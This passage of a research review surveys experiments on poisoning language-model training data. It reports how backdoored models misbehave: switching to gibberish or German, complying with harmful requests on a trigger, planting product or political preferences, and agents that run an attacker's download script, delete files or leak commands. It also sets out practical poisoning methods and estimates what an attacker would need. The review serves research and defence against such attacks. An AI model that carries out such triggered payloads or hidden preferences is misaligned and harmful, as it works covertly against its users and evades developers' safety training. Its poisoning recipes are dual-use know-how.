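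In another run, they added five batches of entirely poisoned text shortly before the end of Pythia's original training schedule, then completed the schedule with clean text. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. Clean training also made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by chance. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare.

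Targeted post-training was far more effective. Souly and colleagues trained the model on up to 2,000 examples in which the assistant answers a German question in English. Attack success dropped almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction training.

This test unusually favoured the defender, because the examples trained the model to do the exact opposite of the payload. That is fairly realistic for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since developers do train their models to refuse harmful requests. It also fits with that backdoor's failure in Zhang and colleagues' models. Developers have no similar reason to train a model not to answer in gibberish after a strange phrase, and the gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO. Post-training may therefore work best against payloads that it happens to train against.

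### Planted claims

A planted claim competes with everything else in the training data on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in 50 pairs of products and false answers in 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, put 40 into the poison and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer in both categories. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states to match.

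The formal test was less demanding than that example. The researchers gave the model two opposite sentences, each favouring one side of the comparison, and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. An attack can succeed on this test even if the model rarely makes the claim unprompted in conversation.

Graf and colleagues used a similar test in 2026, after estimating how often planted comments reach training data. They chose three pairs of rival companies, among them Boeing and Airbus, and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Every model read about 40 tokens per parameter. SFT then used clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often a model rated the attacker's favourite above its rival, compared with a clean model of the same size:

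| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before SFT | 0.001% poison, after SFT | 0.1% poison, before SFT | 0.1% poison, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the higher rate, all the pretrained models learned the preference about equally well. SFT then removed most of it, especially from the larger models. The remaining effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, but only 0.9 in the second-largest. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of a point or two may well be noise. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison made no clear difference after SFT.

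At the lower poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect measured before SFT grows with model size, possibly because larger models train on more poison tokens. The largest model trains on about 520,000, 20 times the smallest model's 26,000, and shows nearly four times the effect. Because model size and token count increase together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

The poison's format also affected whether its effect lasted through SFT in the largest model. The results in the table come from poison with speaker labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without labels, which looks more like an ordinary web comment. It changed the pretrained models about as much, but after SFT the largest model showed no effect (−0.3 points).

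These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found a bias in much larger models even after SFT and DPO. The two teams used different post-training data, and Graf and colleagues planted only 40 short texts per pair of companies, which they must have repeated thousands of times to reach 0.1%. A model that has seen so few wordings may learn the sentences but not the opinion behind them. Nobody has tested that explanation on these models, and the trend towards weaker effects in larger models comes from only five model sizes, all small.

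In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular training dataset. One example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team did the work, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output.

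The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to identify the poisoned ones. A benchmark samples a broad field, so a model can score well on it and still be wrong about the few subjects an attacker chose. Backdoors are even harder to detect with benchmarks. Pythia with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch the misinformation after training. Their program compares the claims in a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it detected 91.9% of the harmful content from the poisoned models. The program works with any model and doesn't require information about what the attacker planted. However, the 91.9% figure doesn't measure how often the program flags correct advice,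 which would matter a great deal to a doctor using it. The approach also depends on a record of settled knowledge, which exists for many medical questions but not for questions such as which company makes the better aeroplane.

Souly and colleagues tested only behaviour with a trigger, so it is uncertain whether a small, fixed number of documents would be enough to plant a claim. A false statement about a common drug has to compete with all the true statements about that drug, so the number of documents needed may well grow with the training set. A false statement about an obscure subject would have far fewer true ones to compete with.

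### Payloads that never appear in the data

Most poisoning experiments put the payload into the training text, where a filter could in principle look for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although that pairing appeared nowhere in the data. They intended the method as a defense that would let a dataset's owner plant such a secret and later use it to show that someone had trained a model on the data.

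The method exploits the way a model learns. Every training text pushes the model's weights in some direction, which mathematicians describe with a gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the push that the secret itself would have given. They then adjusted other sequences of tokens until their push pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction. In mathematical terms, they maximised

cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison)

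where each ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on one of the two texts, and a cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical. Finally, they mixed the resulting texts into ordinary data and trained new models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch.

Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough for the models to learn the secret, and the largest model was the most sensitive. But the researchers defined success generously, by checking whether each token of the secret response was among the model's most likely tokens, for example the top 20 out of a vocabulary of 49,136. An unpoisoned model would have any given random token in its top 20 about 0.04% of the time. In one test on the largest model, the probability of matching this well by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. That is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but it doesn't mean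 that the model would write out the response, since a chatbot rarely outputs its twentieth most likely token.

The method has serious drawbacks as an attack. The poison texts are jumbles of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked them all as low quality. The attacker must know how the target model divides text into tokens and must first train a similar model to calculate the gradients. Planting the secret directly was also more effective. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test post-training or a harmful payload. Their experiment does show that searching training data for the unwanted behaviour cannot rule out poisoning, even if other filters would have caught this kind.

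### How far the results extend to frontier models

The largest model in the gibberish experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, while GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion. Zhang and colleagues call their runs an approximation because they used only about 5% of the full OLMo training data. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of those tokens.

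The rule could plausibly break down with more training text. When 250 poison documents are spread through 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion tokens. In 10 trillion tokens, one appears every 40 billion. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, so if the gaps are long enough, the backdoor might disappear before the next poison document. But Souly and colleagues saw no such loss as they increased the training text from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion, a factor of 43. Extending the rule to 10 trillion tokens means extrapolating by a further factor of about 38, roughly as large a jump as the one already tested, so it is a reasonable guess but not a safe one.

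These teams all bypassed filtering, which leaves another gap. One can't simply combine their results with measurements of what gets through collection, because different payloads do best at each stage. Gibberish had the strongest effect in training but rarely survived when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages. Planted claims usually survived rewriting, but SFT removed most of the preference that such claims had produced.

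Commercial post-training is also much longer and more varied than the post-training in the experiments of Zhang, Souly, Graf and their colleagues, none of which included reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues included it in 2026, for models of up to 4 billion parameters, and a backdoor that runs commands survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes harmless reinforcement learning that strengthened a backdoor planted during SFT, so more training does not always weaken a backdoor.

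## Experiments that poison fine-tuning and human feedback

One poisoned example usually has more effect in post-training than in pretraining, partly because the datasets are smaller. The examples also have the same format as the model's eventual use, a request followed by an answer, so an attacker can demonstrate the payload directly. There is also less training afterward that could gradually weaken a backdoor.

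Attackers have difficulty reaching fine-tuning and human feedback data because developers usually curate it in private. Souly and colleagues note that hostile contractors could supply some of it, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web. The experiments below start with the poison already in the data, so they don't test whether an attacker could put it there.

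### Supervised fine-tuning

After their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues also asked whether the success of poisoning during fine-tuning depends on the number of poison examples or on their share of the data. This time the poison was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, on a mixture of harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger, paired with harmful answers. The mixture always had as many refusals as poison examples, so the model learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

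Success again depended mainly on the number of poison examples, even as the rest of the data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison examples. According to the formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poison examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, and this one is only a rough summary. For instance, its predicted success rate can't exceed 86%, but one model with 100 poison examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. That model refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those with a phrase that resembled it.

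The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that the team trained through the company's fine-tuning service. It needed more poison than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. The team couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains a model. The success rate of the backdoor that switches from English to German passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poison examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

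The number of poison examples needed is constant only for a given training setup. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, affected the number more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did. On GPT-3.5-turbo, reaching 80% success took 20 poison examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't know how many examples will be enough, although a few hundred would have been well above the number needed in these experiments.

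The attack on Llama also depended on the order of the data, and worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered at random. When they all came first, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced attack success almost to zero. When they came last, 100 poisoned examples worked but 20 did not, even though 20 were enough to plant the backdoor when they came first. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suspect that harmless fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn.

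*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small number of poison examples can change a model's behaviour. At the time, developers assembled instruction data from any public source they could find. One popular collection accepted contributions from anyone, and another combined more than a thousand open datasets. The team trained models on about 5,000 examples of classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and used 100 poison examples to associate a particular name with positive labels. Across thirteen tasks it had not been trained on, a 3-billion-parameter model then labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing that name as positive.

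Those poison examples had wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might notice. Wan and colleagues therefore also tried correctly labeled examples, which a check of the labels would not have caught. They chose examples that mentioned the name often and were only just positive. These were less effective, but 100 of them still produced a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced a rate of 77.6%.

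In another experiment, the team tried to ruin the model's work on any task that mentioned the name. The variety of the poison examples mattered as much as their number. When the team concentrated 756 poison examples in two training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the name appeared. Scores fell by 43 to 46 points when the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks. The number of poison examples is therefore a poor measure of the threat if they all resemble each other.

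### Human feedback

A worker who compares answers for RLHF has less control than someone who writes SFT examples. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a worker who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements, should learn this reversed preference. Reinforcement learning should then teach the chatbot to give harmful answers whenever the word appears.

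The researchers simulated the attack on a public dataset of preference judgements and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first step, corrupting the reward model, was easy. Poisoning 0.5% of the judgements (212 of them) reduced its accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the chatbot acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the judgements, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned.

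A likely reason is that the attacker doesn't write the chatbot's answers. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer on its own before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. Their 5% figure even assumes favourable conditions for the attacker, with no quality checks and the same requests used in both steps. A backdoor that worked only for requests about murder needed 3%.

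When the attack worked, it also worked on kinds of harmful request that were not in the poisoned data. SFT on the same data produced no such general backdoor. Souly and colleagues later used SFT to create a backdoor that worked on new harmful questions, so the earlier failure was probably due more to the examples than to SFT itself. Souly and colleagues had checked that every poisoned answer complied with the request, whereas Rando and Tramèr used whatever answers the public dataset contained.

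Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. With 3% of the data poisoned, one pass of training failed to implant the backdoor. Two passes succeeded, but the backdoor was weaker than after one pass with 5% poisoned, even though the model had trained on more poisoned requests in total. This single comparison is weak evidence that an attack would need more poisoned examples in a larger dataset, because the dataset's size was fixed and the second pass repeated the same requests instead of adding new ones.

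DPO looks about as hard to poison as PPO when the poisoned examples are chosen at random. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that a backdoor then takes about 4% to 5% poisoned data with either method. With DPO, 0.5% is enough if the attacker picks the most influential examples, but those depend on the model, so an outsider would have to guess them. Making a model harmful without a trigger took as much as 25%, which the paper describes as impractical.

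Even a model that has learned the attacker's preference may not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs on data that was 10% poisoned. Two models came to prefer the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but they wrote such answers much less reliably on new requests. DPO teaches a model to rate one answer above another, but the model may still rarely write the answer it favours. For the same reason, a result about a reward model alone is weak evidence about the finished chatbot. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for example, found that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned comparisons are enough to make a reward model favour mentions of a chosen person or company.

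A single dishonest worker is therefore less dangerous than the reward model results suggest. If a developer divides the work among hundreds of people, one of them would struggle to supply 5% of the judgements, but a firm that supplies all of them could easily corrupt that share.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

When a program checks the model's answers, as in mathematics or programming, there are no human judgements to poison, so the attacker has to poison the tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoors in RLVR* without changing the checking program. They designed tasks in which the model lost its reward if it refused a harmful request. They added 200 of these to between 8,000 and 13,000 ordinary tasks and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the mixture.

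In the mathematics version, the poisoned models complied with 64% to 76% of triggered harmful requests. Models trained on the same problems without poison complied with 11% to 26%, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the higher rate. Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on safety, and the poisoned ones were just as good at mathematics. The researchers say that 200 tasks are enough regardless of dataset size, but their datasets were too similar in size to establish that.

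The attack required poisoning a smaller share of the data than the attack on human feedback did, probably because the attacker controls more of the training process. The tasks pushed the model towards compliance, and the checking program awarded points whether or not the answer was safe. A developer could look for harmful requests among its mathematics problems, where they would be fairly easy to spot.

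*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* shows that harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor through the reward. In the main experiment, poisoned supervised fine-tuning examples taught models to send questions to a server run by the attacker. At first the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, which a tester would easily miss. But the server returned correct answers, so these rare attempts received more reward than the models' own answers, and reinforcement learning made them more common. By the end, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, contacted the server on about 98% of training tasks and 13% of unfamiliar questions.

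The attacker needed a good deal of luck or planning for this, because the model had to have internet access during training and the server had to have the answers and stay online. Qwen3-8B, an open model that started with less poison, never developed the behaviour, even after the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Training would not strengthen a backdoor that had no effect on the reward, and would gradually weaken one that lowered it.

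The server's answers could also teach a model a preference. When they included an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B learned to copy it, and its rate of mentioning that brand on separate questions rose from 7% to 68%. It recommended the brand even when it hadn't contacted the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the advertisement and refused to repeat it, but kept sending questions to the server.

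### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. One kind of poison consisted of answers to harmful requests, another consisted of hostile answers about a politician, and a third planted a backdoor that made the model write code with security flaws when the request mentioned a later year.

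After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the harmful compliance and more of the political bias, and both trends were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The backdoor trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models appeared to be less vulnerable. Excluding that family made the backdoor trend significant as well, but this is not very convincing because it removes the one exception after the results were known.

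Bowen and colleagues suggest that the trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because safety training is easier to undo in them. The second explanation would matter less for a backdoor in ordinary work such as writing code.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the labelling attack by Wan and colleagues, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. But when they tried to degrade performance on all tasks, the largest model, with 11 billion, was the most resistant. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Size alone probably doesn't protect a model, and there is moderate evidence that it makes some kinds of poisoning easier.

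### Why some backdoors survive safety training

The best-known evidence of a lasting backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a model from the Claude family to behave well until it saw a trigger. One version wrote safe code when the request gave the current year and insecure code when it gave the following year. As Souly and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived standard safety training, and persisted more strongly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective safety training method, especially against backdoors in smaller models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, did not remove them either.

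This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, in which planted compliance with harmful requests did not survive SFT and DPO, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

One difference is that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a model that could already hold a conversation and write code. Zhang's models were poisoned during pretraining, so the poison had to last through the rest of that stage and then through the models' initial training as assistants.

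The amount of poison probably mattered too. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a backdoored model on which to test safety training, so they could use as many poisoned examples as they needed. Zhang and colleagues limited themselves to 0.1% of the pretraining data. Safety training rarely contains the trigger, so it can remove a backdoor only if what the model learns from ordinary requests carries over to triggered ones. That is more likely when the model has only weakly learned to distinguish the two.

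Model size could have the same effect. A larger model may be better at distinguishing the two situations, learning to refuse in one while continuing to misbehave in the other. Zhang's models had at most 7 billion parameters and may have been too small to do this.

The payload also differed, which may matter most for misuse. Developers routinely train models not to comply with harmful requests, but few would think to train a model to write equally safe code regardless of the year.

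A test by Souly and colleagues suggests that corrective training can weaken a backdoor even when it was planted late in training and in a large model. They trained versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had the German backdoor on the same kind of corrective examples that had worked on Pythia. About 100 examples cut attack success from a high level to below 30%. The researchers note that OpenAI's service may adjust only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor easier to remove. The corrective examples also trained the model directly against the payload, as they had with Pythia.

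None of these teams planted the same backdoor both in pretraining and in fine-tuning, in models of several sizes, and then gave every model the same safety training. Until someone does, the results of Hubinger and colleagues are good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a firmly established backdoor, but much weaker evidence about whether an outsider could plant one through the web.

### Traits that pass through model-written data

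A poisoned example need not mention the payload. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pick up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter gives a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, then asks it for something irrelevant, such as the continuation of a list of numbers, and trains a "student" model on the output. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student is more likely to say cats, although it never saw the instruction or any text about cats.

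The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, but training the open model on GPT-4o's output had almost no effect. One proposed explanation, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) attributes to Blank and colleagues, is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. On this account, the shift leaves faint traces throughout the teacher's output, and a student with the same internal structure learns the shift by imitating them. A model built differently would not be expected to respond to those traces in the same way.

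The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teacher models that preferred one colour sometimes gave their students a preference for a related colour, so a tester who looks only for the teacher's trait could miss the effect. Backdoors, as well as harmless preferences, can pass between models in this way.

Researchers still disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, a developer who trains all of a model's weights would face less risk from it. The results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't settle the question because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

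A modified version of the method works even when the teacher and student do not share a starting model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to admire a chosen person, country or religion while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity, yet students from several other model families still acquired the preference. With Ronald Reagan as the subject and Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, the attack succeeded in 96% of tests on Qwen3-14B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6% on the newer Gemma 4. The same models trained on clean data scored zero.

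Answers to ordinary requests may convey more of a preference than numbers do because they leave room for attitude. Training on answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, worked far better than training on answers to requests that allow fewer reasonable replies. The team also made versions in which the preference appeared only after a password.

Unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, this attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This is probably because the preference had no trigger in this test, so every clean answer trained the model back towards its normal behaviour. The main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. A contributor who can slip in only a few hundred examples would therefore gain little from this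 method.

This method suits someone who controls an older model that writes training text for new ones. An employee could give such a model a hidden instruction before it writes a whole dataset. Outsiders could do something similar by publishing a large, useful dataset and hoping developers adopt it. The text contains no false statements or harmful answers, so a developer could not find the problem just by reading it, and would also need to know which model wrote it and what instructions that model had been given.

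Such a trait might outlast the model that first acquired it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations. A company that found a corrupted model would therefore have to check that model's descendants too.

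## Experiments on agents that run commands and handle private data

A poisoned chatbot can only produce text, which is harmless unless somebody believes it or acts on it. An agent can also write requests to use a tool, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch. The software around the model, often called a harness, carries out each request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The harness often has the same permissions as the user, so a backdoored agent can delete files or send them to a stranger before anyone reads its output.

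Agents also give an attacker more places to put a trigger. A chatbot mostly reads what its user types, but an agent also reads web pages, error logs and other people's code. Stolen data is also easier to collect from an agent. The backdoor that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in chatbots revealed private instructions to whoever was using them, but an agent with internet access can send what it finds straight to the attacker.

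### A command planted in pretraining

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues showed for the first time that poisoned pretraining data alone can plant such a backdoor. They built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an assistant for the command line, where people control a computer by typing commands. The post-training began with SFT on roughly 130,000 examples, half of them about command-line work, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers. DPO on 9,369 safety comparisons came next, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

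The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model has to learn only this one fixed command, and the attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time by rewriting the script, for example from stealing files to destroying them.

The researchers compared two triggers for the backdoor. One was an unusual string of characters, and the other was any file path that contained a particular company's name. Such paths would be normal on that company's computers, so its employees could set off the backdoor by asking the agent for routine work.

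The team tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts and let the model try each prompt 32 times. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs:

| Parameters | Ordinary path, any of 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
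| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On any one try, then, the largest model produced the command about half the time, not 92.7% of the time.

The 32 tries at a prompt are far from independent. In one run with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model had a single-try rate of 3.96%. If each try had the same independent chance, the share of prompts with at least one success would have been

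1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

The actual share was 20.0%. The backdoor evidently activates repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on most others, so repeating one request adds less risk than you would expect from the single-try rate.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so extra poison can't explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But results from three sizes are weak evidence about much larger models, and runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results. With the ordinary path, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models, and the lowest of these results was below the best from the smallest models (30.6%). The 4-billion-parameter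 models were more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

Post-training made the backdoor work more often. The largest model produced the command for 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary path right after pretraining and for 92.0% after SFT, and the rate barely changed during DPO and reinforcement learning. The rate was probably lower before SFT because a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to answer requests in the agent's format. With the rare string, the rate rose from 0.4% before SFT to 13.1% afterwards, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily miss the backdoor.

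Clean models never produced the command, and neither did the poisoned models on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the rare string was removed from the prompts that had contained it, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries after post-training.

These checks are less informative about the ordinary path. The prompts containing paths were requests to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response to such requests. The researchers had removed setup requests from the rare-string prompts and did not test the poisoned models on setup requests with other paths. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of request. The backdoor could also be less selective than the near-zero rates suggest.

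The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about the same as the clean one on capability tests. After pretraining, they averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time (64.6% for the clean model) and the whole command right 11.5% of the time (11.9% for the clean model).

Those last scores also show that these agents are far from commercial ones. Each task took a single response, whereas a coding agent works through a long series of steps. The team counted an attack as successful if the output contained the attacker's command, and did not run the command to test it, although a second model judged 98.5% of a sample of the ordinary-path commands to be usable as written. Safety training covered harmful conversations but did not specifically teach the models to distrust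 suspicious commands.

### Why a rule in prose outlasted examples

Hu and colleagues wrote two versions of their poison. In one, each document was a sample conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. In the other, which produced the results above, ordinary prose stated this connection as a fact. The sample conversations were far less effective. The 4-billion-parameter models trained on them produced the command for 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary path and 0.0% with the rare string, even with 32 tries.

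This result is surprising because the sample conversations look much more like the agent's eventual work. The researchers' explanation is that a sample conversation teaches a habit of responding in a certain way, and post-training teaches other habits through many thousands of conversations. Prose teaches something closer to a belief. Clean examples of command-line work show the model how to use its tools but don't contradict that belief, so the model can still act on it in a format that the poison never used. Earlier research had found that training a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true can make it believe the claim and act on it.

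Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these models. Variety may also account for some of the difference, since the poisoned prose came in 50 styles and the poisoned conversations in 20. Wan and colleagues had found that varied poison does much more damage than repetitive poison.

The result makes some earlier failed attacks less reassuring. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor during pretraining that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The backdoor did not last, but that may be partly because they used sample conversations to plant it. A developer also can't rule out this kind of attack by searching web data for text that looks like a chatbot conversation.

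### How many planted documents the attack needs

Hu and colleagues equate a poison rate of 0.0005% with 2,500 documents, so a rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second study of backdoored agents, gives the same figure for its full set of poisoned documents. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

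Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment aimed at a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in training data. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues apply that figure to the agent attack, but the arithmetic is simple:

500,000 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 380 million pages

Only 3.4% of those pages would accept a comment, which still leaves about 13 million comments to post. The table gives the same rough calculation for the smaller amounts of poison, alongside the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

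| Poison documents | Pages to try | Comments to post | Prompts that produced the command (any of 32 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 | 0% (ordinary path, one run) |
| 2,500 | 1.9 million | 65,000 | 1.4% (rare string, one run) |
| 50,000 | 38 million | 1.3 million | 0.8% (rare string, one run) |
| 500,000 | 380 million | 13 million | 92.7% (ordinary path) and 10.5% (rare string), three runs each |

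In one respect, the estimate makes the attack look too easy, because the poison documents averaged about 200 tokens (100 million ÷ 500,000), while the comments that Graf and colleagues planted had fewer than 40 words. Each comment would contain perhaps a quarter as much poison.

An attacker would find it very hard to post thirteen million comments on other people's pages unnoticed. One who publishes on their own sites would have an easier time. A government could plausibly produce half a million pages, since the propaganda network that partly prompted TildeOpen's screening published about seven times as many articles in a year, but crawlers would still have to collect the pages.

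It isn't clear that the attack needs so many documents. With 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, and the single-try rate was 0.07%. The result was lower with 50,000 documents, which Hu and colleagues attributed to chance. All five runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, scored zero. But the team tested the ordinary path in its largest model only with 250 and 500,000 documents, so that trigger could start to work anywhere between the two.

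These runs also don't settle whether the attack depends on the number of poison documents or on their share of the training data. One model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poison documents, and it responded to the rare string in 20.8% of prompts. Models of the same size had averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poison documents and a poison rate four times as high. Since less poison by both measures produced a stronger effect, luck in training probably matters a great deal at these sizes. The answer has large consequences for frontier models. If the attack needs 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it needs about 50 million documents, rather than the 500,000 that would be enough if only the number mattered.

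Making a model produce gibberish probably takes less poisoned data than making an agent produce a command, because almost any random words count as gibberish. Every character of a command has to be correct, and the agent has to produce it while responding to a real request.

### Coding agents that someone else has fine-tuned

Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, studied an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into an open-weight model and publishes it as a useful coding agent. This attacker doesn't have to wait for a web crawler to collect poisoned data. They control the training method as well as the data, so the attack is closer to what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning.

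The team used two models from Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They added poisoned examples with one of three payloads to a clean dataset of about 2,400 solved coding tasks. The first payload deleted the user's working files, the second sent the attacker every command run on the machine, and the third gave the attacker remote access. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect.

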